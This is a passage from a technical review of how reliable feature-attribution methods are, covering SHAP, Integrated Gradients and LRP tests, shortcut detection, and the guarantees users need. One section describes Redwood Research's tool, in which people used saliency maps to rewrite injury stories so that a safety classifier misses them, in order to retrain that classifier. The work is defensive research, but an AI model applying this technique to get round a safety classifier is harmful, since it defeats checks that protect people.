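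The 75.4% may overstate how many people use the rule. SHAP software can plot the scores of many examples against their feature values. A researcher who sees high scores at high incomes and low scores at low incomes can correctly conclude that the output generally rises with income. This conclusion is also about direction, but it uses each example's income as well as its score. The experiments are more relevant to someone who receives a single list of scores, such as a loan applicant.

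The practical lesson still holds for that applicant, but the recourse experiments don't distinguish between two reasons the advice could be bad. If the networks are nearly linear in the relevant features, telling the applicant how to use the distance from the mean would fix most of the problem. If the networks' response to those features often reverses direction, no instruction for reading the scores would be reliable.

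### Spurious features

The spurious-feature test ignores the sign of the score, so the sign flip can't explain its poor results. In a linear model, a feature with no effect always scores 0, and a feature with an effect gets a nonzero score unless the example is exactly at the mean. A test based on the size of the score can therefore succeed on benign models, so a curve near the diagonal is stronger evidence against the scores here than in the recourse test.

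A feature's distance from the mean still affects its score, because the size of the score is the size of the slope multiplied by that distance. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* points out that a mean baseline makes parts of an image that resemble the mean look less important. The same happens with tabular features. A slope of 2 at a distance of 0.1 gives a score of 0.2, while a slope of 0.2 at a distance of 3 gives 0.6, so the feature with the weaker local effect gets the larger score.

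Distance spoils the test mainly when the slopes are similar or when some examples lie very close to the mean. Suppose the line between "flat" and "varying" falls between slopes of 1 and 1.2, and examples lie 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 units from the mean. The scores are then 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for the smaller slope, and 0.6, 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 for the larger one. If we pick one score from each group at random, the one with the larger slope is higher in only 10 of the 16 pairs. The area under the curve is about 0.63, even though dividing by the distance would separate the groups perfectly. With slopes of 0.2 and 2 and the same distances, the scores run from 0.1 to 0.8 and from 1 to 8, so the larger slope has the higher score in all 16 pairs.

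### Images and single pixels

Which side of the mean a pixel value falls on can't explain the image results either. Bilodeau and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, so no value could fall below a baseline of zero, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients still did no better than chance.

Black pixels may account for some of this, because with a black baseline they score 0 whatever the network does.

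But the plain gradient, which has no baseline, was also close to chance on images. The theorem doesn't cover it, because it isn't a complete method. Since methods did poorly on images whether or not the theorem covers them, these results are only weak evidence that completeness and linearity caused the problem.

Part of the difficulty may be that each feature was a single pixel. Changing one of the thousands of numbers in an image by a tenth of its range usually has little effect on the output. Practical questions tend to be about larger regions. If a watermark covers 100 pixels and each one shifts the output by 0.001, the whole watermark could shift it by 0.1 if the effects add up. An auditor would care about this combined effect, which a test of single pixels doesn't measure.

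Scores for such small effects are also hard to estimate. Computing exact SHAP scores for thousands of features is infeasible, so the experiments used approximations. Suppose a pixel's true score is 0.001, and the change in output from switching that pixel has a standard deviation of 0.05 across random draws. It would then take 10,000 draws to reduce the standard error to half the score. But sampling error is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor results, because Integrated Gradients doesn't need to sample orders of features and did about as badly.

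The networks were small by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on larger or newer ones. Larger networks could respond to single features more smoothly or in more complicated ways, and the original results give no basis for predicting which.

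## What have other tests on trained models found?

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether scores show how a model's output changes when one feature changes slightly. Most other tests on trained models check whether scores reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut that the experimenters planted, the effect of deleting a word, or the most important feature across a whole dataset. A method can fail at one of these tasks and succeed at another, so a bad result on planted shortcuts, for example, is weak evidence about how well the method works for recourse.

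### Watermarks on cats and dogs

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) revisits one of the best-known successes of attribution. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a network that told horses from cars. LRP works backward through the network, dividing each unit's share of the output among the units that feed into it. It highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other. People usually conclude that LRP revealed what the network had learned. Clark and colleagues wanted to know whether the watermark would have stood out anyway, because it is also bright and sharp-edged.

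The test used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, with networks trained on three versions of the set. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, which made it a clue to the class. In the balanced version, half of each had the watermark, and in the third version no image did. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for telling dogs from cats.

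| Watermark in the training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| none | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks relied on the watermark, because their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once it stopped being a clue. The balanced networks did equally well on all three kinds of test image.

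Clark and colleagues then explained the networks' outputs for test images with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation to SHAP), two versions of LRP, and an older method called Deconvolution. For each image they divided the average size of the scores in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether a network had trained on confounded or balanced images accounted for only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

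The scores were therefore almost useless for distinguishing a network that relied on the watermark from one that had learned to discount it, which is a serious failure for anyone looking for shortcuts. But the scores may still have been right about the networks themselves. The watermark scored highest in networks trained without watermarks, and the last row of the table suggests that these networks did respond to it, since their performance dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the dogs had one. Clark and colleagues define the right answer by whether the watermark was a clue in the training data, while the theorem defines it by whether the function's output changes.

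The scores for the balanced networks are harder to justify, since the watermark barely affected those networks' performance. Part of the problem may be that the ratio ignores signs. Two watermark pixels with scores of +0.01 and −0.01 have the same average size, 0.01, as two pixels that both score +0.01, but the first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 0.02. Clark and colleagues point out that a network can use watermark pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it, which could produce scores that cancel out. Adding up the signed scores over the whole watermark might separate the two kinds of network better.

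Another of their experiments points to a simpler cause, the size of the pixel values. The watermark makes pixels brighter, which normally gives them larger values. Clark and colleagues repeated the study with inverted coding, in which 0 means white and 1 means black. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about as well, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients also showed this reversal in the confounded and balanced networks.

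This is expected of Integrated Gradients because the method multiplies a pixel's average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of 0 and an average slope of 0.1, brightening a pixel from 0.5 to 0.8 raises its score from 0.05 to 0.08. In the inverted coding, the same pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.2, so the size of its score falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Multiplying by distance also undermines the raw-score rule for recourse.

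Clark and colleagues found much the same with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, in which they changed the brightness of entire images. The performance of networks that had learned to use brightness as a clue fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness was no longer informative. Every method except Deconvolution assigned more of the importance to the lightness channel in brighter images and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learned. Deconvolution gave altered images higher lightness scores only in the networks that used brightness as a clue, which is what a user would want. All these results come from one standard type of convolutional network, with the methods at their default settings.

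### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had earlier planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that always appeared with one class. They also measured whether each network used the shortcut. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the tagged class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. This test, like the theorem, uses the network's behaviour to define the right answer.

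They compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A useful method should produce a map that matches the ideal one when the network relies on the tag, but not when a normal network is given the same tagged image.

| Task | Method | Network relies on the tag | Normal network |
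|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee arthritis | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The methods highlight the tag in networks that rely on it, but also in networks that don't. Integrated Gradients separates the two kinds of network reasonably well on bone age but barely on dog breeds, where the gradient map resembles the tag more closely in the normal network. Someone with a single network sees only one of the two figures, and 0.77 would look like strong evidence of a shortcut. These false alarms fit with what Clark and colleagues later found. The methods did worse still with the blurred background, which they all struggled to reveal even in networks that depended on it. Adebayo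 and colleagues note that earlier work with planted image features had also found attributions ineffective for signals that people can't easily see.

They were mainly interested in shortcuts that the user doesn't know about. If none of the images the user inspects has a tag, no attribution map can highlight one. At best, the maps could look odd in some other way. On clean images, the maps from tag-reliant and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. But maps from two normal networks trained from different starting points would also differ somewhat, and the user couldn't infer from such a difference that a network relies on a hospital tag.

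Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. The median for the SmoothGrad group stayed at 3 even when people knew which shortcuts to look for. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly predictions depend on a concept the user has defined.

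Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that existing ways of evaluating whether explanations help to detect unknown shortcuts had serious weaknesses, and that some explanations may help after all. They call for new techniques that make better use of the information in explanations. Both sides could be right, because a map may contain traces of a shortcut that a statistical comparison picks up but a person looking at the map does not.

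### Deleting words

Experimenters can measure a word's effect on a text model by deleting the word and running the model again. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this with BERT, an early language model, trained to classify the sentiment of short texts (the SST dataset) and longer film reviews (IMDB). The paper reports how well each method's scores correlated with the effects of deleting single tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

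They also deleted tokens cumulatively, once starting with the highest-scoring tokens and once with the lowest. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly in the first case and stay high for longer in the second, so a larger gap between the two curves is better. AttnLRP and CP-LRP are versions of LRP for transformers such as BERT. CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants.

| Scores from | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
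|---|---|---|---|---|
| deleting each token | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Integrated Gradients did badly on both measures, though its correlations may look worse than they are because You et al. rescale each list of scores to sum to one. If the original total is negative, rescaling reverses every sign in the list. If this happens to only one of the two lists being compared, the correlation for that text is also reversed, and averaging over such texts would pull the result towards zero. But the cumulative gaps are also poor, so rescaling is unlikely to be the full explanation.

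The two measures disagree about which scores are best. Both versions of LRP have a larger gap than single deletion, and on the long reviews their gap is about twice as large. This could be because long reviews tend to repeat themselves. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough to make the output 1 instead of 0. Deleting one changes nothing, so single deletion gives both a score of 0. Deleting both lowers the output to 0, which only a method that ranks both words highly would predict. A user who asks what happens without "superb" therefore needs different scores from one who asks which words the output depends on.

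You et al. trace part of LRP's error to its rules. When two quantities are multiplied, AttnLRP gives each one half of the credit. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, a network that multiplies 2 and 3 first gives the three inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12, and one that multiplies 3 and 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Both networks compute the same function, and setting any input to zero reduces the output to zero. In two small image networks that differed only in their order of multiplication, the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was 0.79, when it should have been 1. Integrated Gradients passed this check perfectly.

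*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes a method that also follows the influence of words the model generates along the way, instead of linking the answer directly to the prompt. In deletion tests on 500 examples from two question-answering datasets, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of about 8 billion parameters, the method improved on plain token attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16%. These results are good evidence that the method ranks tokens better than plain token attribution does, but a relative improvement doesn't show how often a highly ranked token really matters.

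Deletion tests also have a weakness, because text with missing words may be unlike anything in the model's training data. You et al. acknowledge this problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for it by defining an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance and the model's training included such changes. Under this definition, scores for masked words can be faithful only if the model was trained on text with masked words.

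### Planted words and other successes

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in text datasets. They invented tokens that appeared nowhere in the original data and added examples in which those tokens alone determined the label. In the simplest design, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In a harder design, these tokens determined the label only if a third token was also present. In another, the label depended on the order of two tokens. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger.

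They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts whose labels followed the shortcut, the BERT and LSTM models (an LSTM is an older type of language network) were at least 99.7% accurate. The same models trained without the planted examples were 50% accurate, no better than chance. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important words in those texts, and a good method should rank them at the top.

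Some of the most popular settings did poorly even on simple shortcuts, but a method that other researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked "remarkably well" for BERT. Details such as the baseline, or how the user combines the numbers representing a word into one score, made a large difference. In one film-review sentence, the word "eastwood" had the highest score under one version of the gradient, a middling score under Integrated Gradients and the lowest under LIME. So attributions can find a planted word if the method suits the kind of model and shortcut. Bastings and colleagues suggest choosing a method by planting a shortcut of the suspected kind and seeing which method reveals it.

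Heatmaps have also contributed to real discoveries. In medical imaging, they helped reveal that classifiers were using doctors' marks or tags, and other classifiers turned out to use the borders of aeroplane photographs. Clark and colleagues' results weaken these cases as evidence that heatmaps show what a model relies on, because a conspicuous mark may light up whether or not the model uses it. A heatmap can still be useful without that evidence. If it draws someone's attention to a ruler or a tag, that person can remove the mark, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes.

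Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used attributions in this way in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. They then paid people to write examples of injuries it missed, so they could retrain it on them. Writing these by hand was slow, especially once the classifier had improved.

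To speed this up, they gave people a text with an injury in it and a tool for editing it. The goal was to lower the classifier's injury score while keeping the injury in the story. The tool displayed a saliency map, which gives each token an attribution score. Clicking on a token brought up a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the injury score. In an informal experiment, people produced failures ten times as fast with the tool. They used it to write more than 6,000 examples for training and validation, compared with about 1,700 written without it.

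Besides the saliency map, people were helped by a ready-made text to start from and a list of replacements whose effects the tool had already computed by running the classifier. They needed the map only to choose where to click. If it pointed to the wrong token, they would see from the list that no replacement there helped much, and they would lose a few seconds. Queries to the model provided the information that scores can't be guaranteed to provide under the theorem.

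### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Caraker and colleagues studied a different weakness, the instability of feature rankings across retrained models. SHAP users often rank a model's features globally by the average size of their scores over many examples. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets using XGBoost, a popular library for boosted decision trees, and changed only the random seed. They then looked for pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 whose order in the ranking changed from model to model.

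Caraker and colleagues called a dataset unstable if at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more. Part of that difference comes from the definition, because datasets with more features have more pairs and one unstable pair is enough. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of being unstable, 10 pairs would make a dataset unstable 40% of the time, and 100 pairs would do so more than 99% of the time. So the 68% doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. They believe the true share of unstable datasets is higher, but they give two different figures, 32% and 60%, for their survey's power to detect instability.

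The flips follow from a simple formula. Let Δ be the average gap in importance between two features over many retrained models, and σ the standard deviation of that gap. If the gap is normally distributed, the order flips with probability

flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When the gap equals its standard deviation, this gives 16%, and when it is twice as large, about 2%. In 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula was accurate when the ratio was above 0.5. Below that, it predicted flips in 40% of models, but only 18% flipped.

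Two correlated features swap places in an importance ranking only if they are also about equally important. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell nucleus size have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of cases. In data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much, and the order never changed.

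The survey used only tree models. Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 neural networks on the breast cancer data, and 87% of all feature pairs were unstable, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Sampling error in the SHAP scores can't explain most of this, since recomputing the scores 20 times for a single network made only 11% of pairs unstable. Some of the instability came from changing the test examples between runs. For XGBoost, using the same examples in every run reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

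Individual explanations can change too. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for the refusal depended on the model.

This is nearly the reverse of the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, in which models that behave differently have the same scores. Here, the models have different scores because training has led them to rely to different degrees on two similar features, and each set of scores may describe its own model correctly. Caraker and colleagues also tested their own impossibility theorem, which says that rankings of correlated features can flip. They retrained models on real datasets and found that the theorem's conditions hold for some datasets but not others. A similar test would help with the dispute over Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

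### Which failures have the theorem's cause?

In the theorem, the scores are misleading because of the model's behaviour far from the example. The plain gradient doesn't depend on that behaviour, so comparing it with other methods gives a rough way to diagnose their failures. In the dog breed and hospital tag tests, the gradient's false alarms were as strong as those of Integrated Gradients, so distant behaviour can't be the main cause. It also can't explain why LRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication, or why inverting the colours changes how much importance a watermark gets.

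Repetition in text matches the theorem more closely. In the review with "superb" and "wonderful", SHAP with a fully masked text as the baseline gives each word ½. Each score comes entirely from texts in which the other word is masked, while deleting either word alone from the actual review has no effect. The theorem relies on the same mechanism, with continuous features instead of words, and this example shows that it can arise in an ordinary review that praises a film twice.

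The same mechanism may explain some of the poor results of Integrated Gradients on BERT. Words enter BERT as lists of numbers, and Integrated Gradients averages slopes over blends of those numbers and the baseline's. These blends correspond to no real text. Integrated Gradients may also represent a missing word differently from the way You and colleagues delete one, which would lower the agreement for another reason. Comparing deletion with exact SHAP scores that mask words in the same way would remove this difference. Any remaining disagreement would have to come from interactions between words, which studies of other language models have found to be substantial.

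Some benchmarks couldn't detect the failure the theorem describes even if it were common. *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies models built from known formulas, so the correct attributions can be calculated. It defines them relative to a baseline to capture a feature's full effect and not only small local changes. For the curve 4x − x² at x = 3, a benchmark with that definition would count the score of +3 as correct and the slope of −2 as an error. A method could get full marks and still lead someone seeking recourse to change a feature in the wrong direction.

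None of these tests moved a continuous feature slightly and compared the result with its SHAP or Integrated Gradients score. They give good reasons to distrust heatmaps for detecting shortcuts, and to distrust rankings of correlated features that come from a single model. For recourse on tabular data, the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues remain the most direct evidence, though the rule they used is open to doubt.

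## What must a user know or check before relying on an attribution?

If a bank's network is nearly linear in an applicant's income, the applicant can divide the income score by income's distance from the baseline to see which way the output moves as income rises. But the applicant can't tell from the scores that the network is nearly linear, because a V-shaped model could have produced the same ones. Although trained networks may well be benign in general, whether the applicant can assume that this one is depends on what they know about it.

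*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about counterfactual explanations, which show a rejected applicant a similar input that the model would have accepted. In its example, a 32-year-old with $4,000 in a current account learns that $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save the difference by age 34, which assumes that being two years older won't undo the approval and that a balance above $14,000 is no worse than exactly $14,000. A bank might be unlikely to use a model that violates these assumptions, but the applicant "cannot take this for granted". She needs either a reliable statement about the model or a way to check it.

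### How much an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues worked out which statements about a model are strong enough, in the 2025 paper later retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. An explanation counts as informative if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set F of functions that still fit what the user knows, including the prediction at x:

R_n(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i) ]

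Here x_1, …, x_n are random inputs, and each label σ_i is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The formula measures how well the best function in the set F can match these random labels.

Suppose a user knows that a model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, and that it predicts 0 at 0.5. One input, x_1, is drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] and given a random label of 1 or −1. For either label, the line that fits best has a label times prediction of |x_1 − 0.5|. This averages 0.625, which is the complexity. Once the user learns the slope, only one line remains. Its prediction matches the label's sign half the time, so the product averages 0 and the complexity drops to 0.

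An attribution must rule out more than a few of the functions the model could be. For example, a decision tree of depth three has zero gradient almost everywhere, so a zero gradient at x rules out only the trees that have a step exactly at x. The remaining trees fit random labels as well as the full set does.

The main results come in pairs, all for functions with bounded outputs.

| Explanation | Not informative over | Informative over |
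|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials; differentiable functions within ε of a straight line | linear functions; functions with bounded, slowly changing gradients; polynomials of limited degree with bounded coefficients |
| SHAP scores | trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | trees with a known depth limit |
| One input that gets the opposite decision | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees with a known depth limit |

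The nearly straight functions in the first row, which Günther and colleagues call "noisy linear", show that a model can be simple overall and still have a useless gradient. This is possible because, as with all differentiable functions, one can bend the model near x to give it the reported gradient without changing its values at the labelled inputs.

SHAP can do better than the gradient on this class. For example, the rippled line f(t) = −t + 0.01·sin(200t) has a gradient of +0.72 at t = 0.5, but its SHAP score there is −0.505 when the baseline is spread evenly over [−1, 1]. A user who knows that the model stays within 0.01 of some straight line can infer that the score is within 0.02 of that line's score. The line's slope must therefore be between −1.05 and −0.97, so raising the feature by 0.1 must lower the output by at least 0.077. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, because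 no V-shaped function with a substantial bend is that close to a straight line. So a user needs to know that the model is close to a straight line overall before relying on SHAP, or that its slope changes slowly near x before relying on the gradient.

The result for trees is less encouraging than it looks, because the argument for it uses only the total of the SHAP scores. The scores at x depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any set of random labels with tiny leaves that avoid all those inputs, and use the rest of the space to produce the required scores. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and if fitting the labels uses all of them, its average output can't vary much. By completeness, the scores add up to the prediction at x minus the average output, so they rule out any tree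 with a different average. A provider who published the prediction and the model's average output would reveal as much.

Even with a strict depth limit, an informative score can be insufficient to answer the user's question. Suppose two trees both output 0 when a feature t is between 0 and 0.55. The first outputs −0.45 below 0 and 1 above 0.55, and the second outputs the same values with the signs reversed. Both trees have a depth of two, predict 0 at the example t = 0.5, and average 0 over the baseline, so the feature gets a score of 0 in both. Yet raising t by 0.1 raises the first tree's output by 1 and lowers the second's by 1.

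Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and they say they don't measure how much information an explanation provides. They illustrate this with β, the limit on how fast a gradient can change. When β = 0, the model is linear, so the gradient and the prediction together determine it completely. As β grows, the gradient provides less information about the model, and they leave open how small β must be for the gradient to be useful in practice.

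### What a provider can vouch for

A provider often can't promise that a whole model is simple, but may be able to promise that it behaves well near x. Günther and colleagues call a gradient explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius r and a rate δ such that the gradients at any two inputs within r of x differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. (This δ is a rate, unlike the radius δ in the definition of local behaviour.) Such an explanation is informative over all differentiable functions with bounded gradients, but the gradient alone is not.

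For example, suppose the reported slope is +1, with r = 0.1 and δ = 5. The slope stays at or above 0.5 within the region, so raising the feature by 0.1 raises the output by at least 0.075. For the rippled line, an honest provider would have to report a rate of about 400, so the user would know not to rely on the slope.

Günther and colleagues extended the idea to SHAP in the 2026 paper. The provider names a region around x and a tolerance for each feature, and promises that no score in the region differs from the reported one by more than its tolerance. The scores are then informative if the region has positive probability and the tolerances are small enough. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves that a limit on the model's steepness also limits how fast SHAP scores change between inputs, so a provider who knows such a limit can derive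 tolerances from it.

A guarantee that attribution scores stay close to their reported values within a region mainly shows that the model's output is nearly flat there. A prediction is the average output plus all the scores, so if ten scores each stay within 0.01 of their reported values, the prediction stays within 0.1. An auditor can conclude that no feature has an effect larger than 0.1 on this example inside the region, but a loan applicant still doesn't know which way to change the features to get a better result.

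Promises about counterfactuals can be more practical. The 2026 paper proposes "explanation cards", which state in plain language what a user may conclude. One card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to raise their savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It says that any larger amount also works as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but that changing jobs or having a different number of dependants could alter the decision. The provider has checked that larger amounts work, so the applicant doesn't have to assume it.

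*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, so anyone who reports a heatmap or a ranking should also report the choices behind it, such as the baseline and the path. Reporting these choices prevents some mistakes, such as comparing scores that have different baselines. But it can't distinguish the line from the V, which both received −0.5 from the same method with the same baseline, so the user also needs information about the model.

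Users also have to trust the provider's promise. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an outside auditor, or a group of users, who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check them for consistency. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries required. That number can be large when a promise covers only a small region. If a promise applies to one applicant in 10,000, an auditor who samples applicants at random needs about 10,000 of them to find one it applies to.

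### Running the model instead

Someone who can run the model doesn't need most of these guarantees. A loan applicant who wants to know the effect of €5,000 more income can run the model once on the same application with the higher income. The result is exact for that change, however irregular the model is elsewhere.

Checking that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range takes more queries and one assumption. Theorem 5.1 of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes that the model's output changes by at most L per unit of the feature. The user picks n random values of the feature between x_j and x_j + δ, runs the model on each, and concludes that the model responds to the feature if any output differs from the one at x. If the output is constant over this range, the test never reports a response, so the test's specificity is 1.

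For the sensitivity, suppose the output shifts by ε at some point in the range. Since it can't change faster than L, it must still differ from its original value at every point less than ε/L away. Those points form a stretch of length 2ε/L, and a random query lands in it with probability 2ε/(Lδ). The chance that at least one of n queries does so is

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five queries together have a 92% chance. A steepness limit therefore makes direct queries reliable, but it doesn't make SHAP reliable.

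The formula overestimates the chance of finding an effect if the output shifts by 0.01 only at the far end of the range, because half of the stretch then lies outside the range. Each query has a 20% chance of success, and five queries find the effect only 67% of the time. The user can avoid this by choosing fixed values instead of random ones. Three queries, at one-sixth, one-half and five-sixths of the range, leave no point more than 0.0084 away from a query, so at least one of them will detect a shift of 0.01.

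If the user doesn't know L, no finite number of queries can exclude a narrow spike between the queried points. If L could be as high as 100, it would take about 250 evenly spaced queries to do what three do when L is 1.

Checking every joint change of several features takes many more queries. With p features, a random query succeeds with probability (2ε/(Lδ))^p, where L now limits the output's change relative to the largest change in any one feature. For ten pixels of a watermark and the same numbers as before, this probability is about 1 in 9,500, and reaching 90% sensitivity takes about 22,000 queries. Bilodeau and colleagues report roughly 20,000.

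The problem at the edge of the range also becomes much worse. If the output responds only when all ten pixels are near their largest change, each query is 1,024 times less likely to succeed, and the user needs more than 22 million queries. A grid with three values per pixel needs only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries to find any shift of 0.01 with certainty. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no querying strategy can avoid the growth entirely, and their lower bound for this example is about 900 queries.

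These numbers apply to ruling out an effect for every combination of pixel values. An auditor usually has a narrower question, such as whether the prediction changes when the watermark is removed from the image. Answering that takes one query, on the edited image.

Querying the network directly can also take less computation than the attribution. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues found the true answer for each feature by running the network on 20 altered copies of the example, which comes to 200 runs for ten features. To estimate the SHAP scores, they used 500 subsets of features and 100 training examples, which can require up to 50,000 runs. For ten features, the scores can therefore take up to 250 times as many runs as the direct queries, and they failed to predict the answers those queries gave.

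### Comparing scores at two inputs

A user who has only attributions can still learn more by asking for a second one, which is how the scores at 0.5 and 0.6 told the falling line from the V. The same comparison works in any additive model, however many features it has. If x′ is a copy of x in which only feature j has changed, the difference between that feature's two scores is exactly the change in output:

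φ_j(x′) − φ_j(x) = f_j(x′_j) − f_j(x_j) = f(x′) − f(x)

With interactions, changing feature j can alter the scores of other features too. Completeness still guarantees that the changes in all the scores add up to the change in output, but the change in feature j's own score may even have the wrong sign. Consider

f(x_1, x_2) = −1.5x_1 + x_1x_2

with a baseline in which the features are independent and have a mean of 0. SHAP divides the interaction x_1x_2 equally between the two features. Raising x_1 from 1 to 2 while x_2 stays at 2 has these effects:

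| | At (1, 2) | At (2, 2) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of feature 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Score of feature 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Output | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

Someone who looked only at the scores of feature 1 would conclude that raising it lowers the output.

Günther and colleagues show this in a model that predicts heart disease. Among the 50 patients most similar to a given patient, the SHAP score for age rises with age. But when they vary only that patient's age, the predicted risk falls as age rises. Other features' scores must therefore fall as age rises. The researchers suggest that exercise-induced angina may be involved, since it might raise the predicted risk only at certain ages.

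*InstaSHAP* (2025) proves that SHAP succeeds on every model in a class if and only if none of them has interactions. When a model has interactions, SHAP scores can't show whether features reinforce or duplicate each other. In the review where either "superb" or "wonderful" was enough for a positive result, each word scored ½. Each would also score ½ if both words were necessary, but then deleting either one would lower the output to 0. The theorem is compatible with the additive counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it concerns what the scores can represent across all inputs, while the counterexamples concern the scores at a single input.

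For additive models built from deep trees, two scores together reveal exactly how the output changes between two inputs. This seems to contradict the 2025 paper by Günther and colleagues, which has a negative result covering these models. They write that their negative results extend to any number of explanations: if each one is uninformative, so is the whole set.

The two statements are consistent because an explanation counts as informative only if it narrows the outputs the model could give at new, randomly chosen inputs. Two scores determine the change between two particular inputs but leave a deep tree's outputs unconstrained almost everywhere else, so they can be uninformative by this definition and still answer the user's question. Similarly, the counterfactual "You would get the loan with $14,000" is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function, but it is a complete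 answer for an applicant who reaches exactly that balance and changes nothing else.

The claim doesn't follow from the definition in general either, because two facts can each be uninformative alone but informative together. For example, you can't tell from one coin toss whether two tosses match, but you can if you know both results. Günther and colleagues offer no proof in the main text. The extension is straightforward for gradients over all differentiable functions, since you can bend a function near ten inputs as easily as near one.

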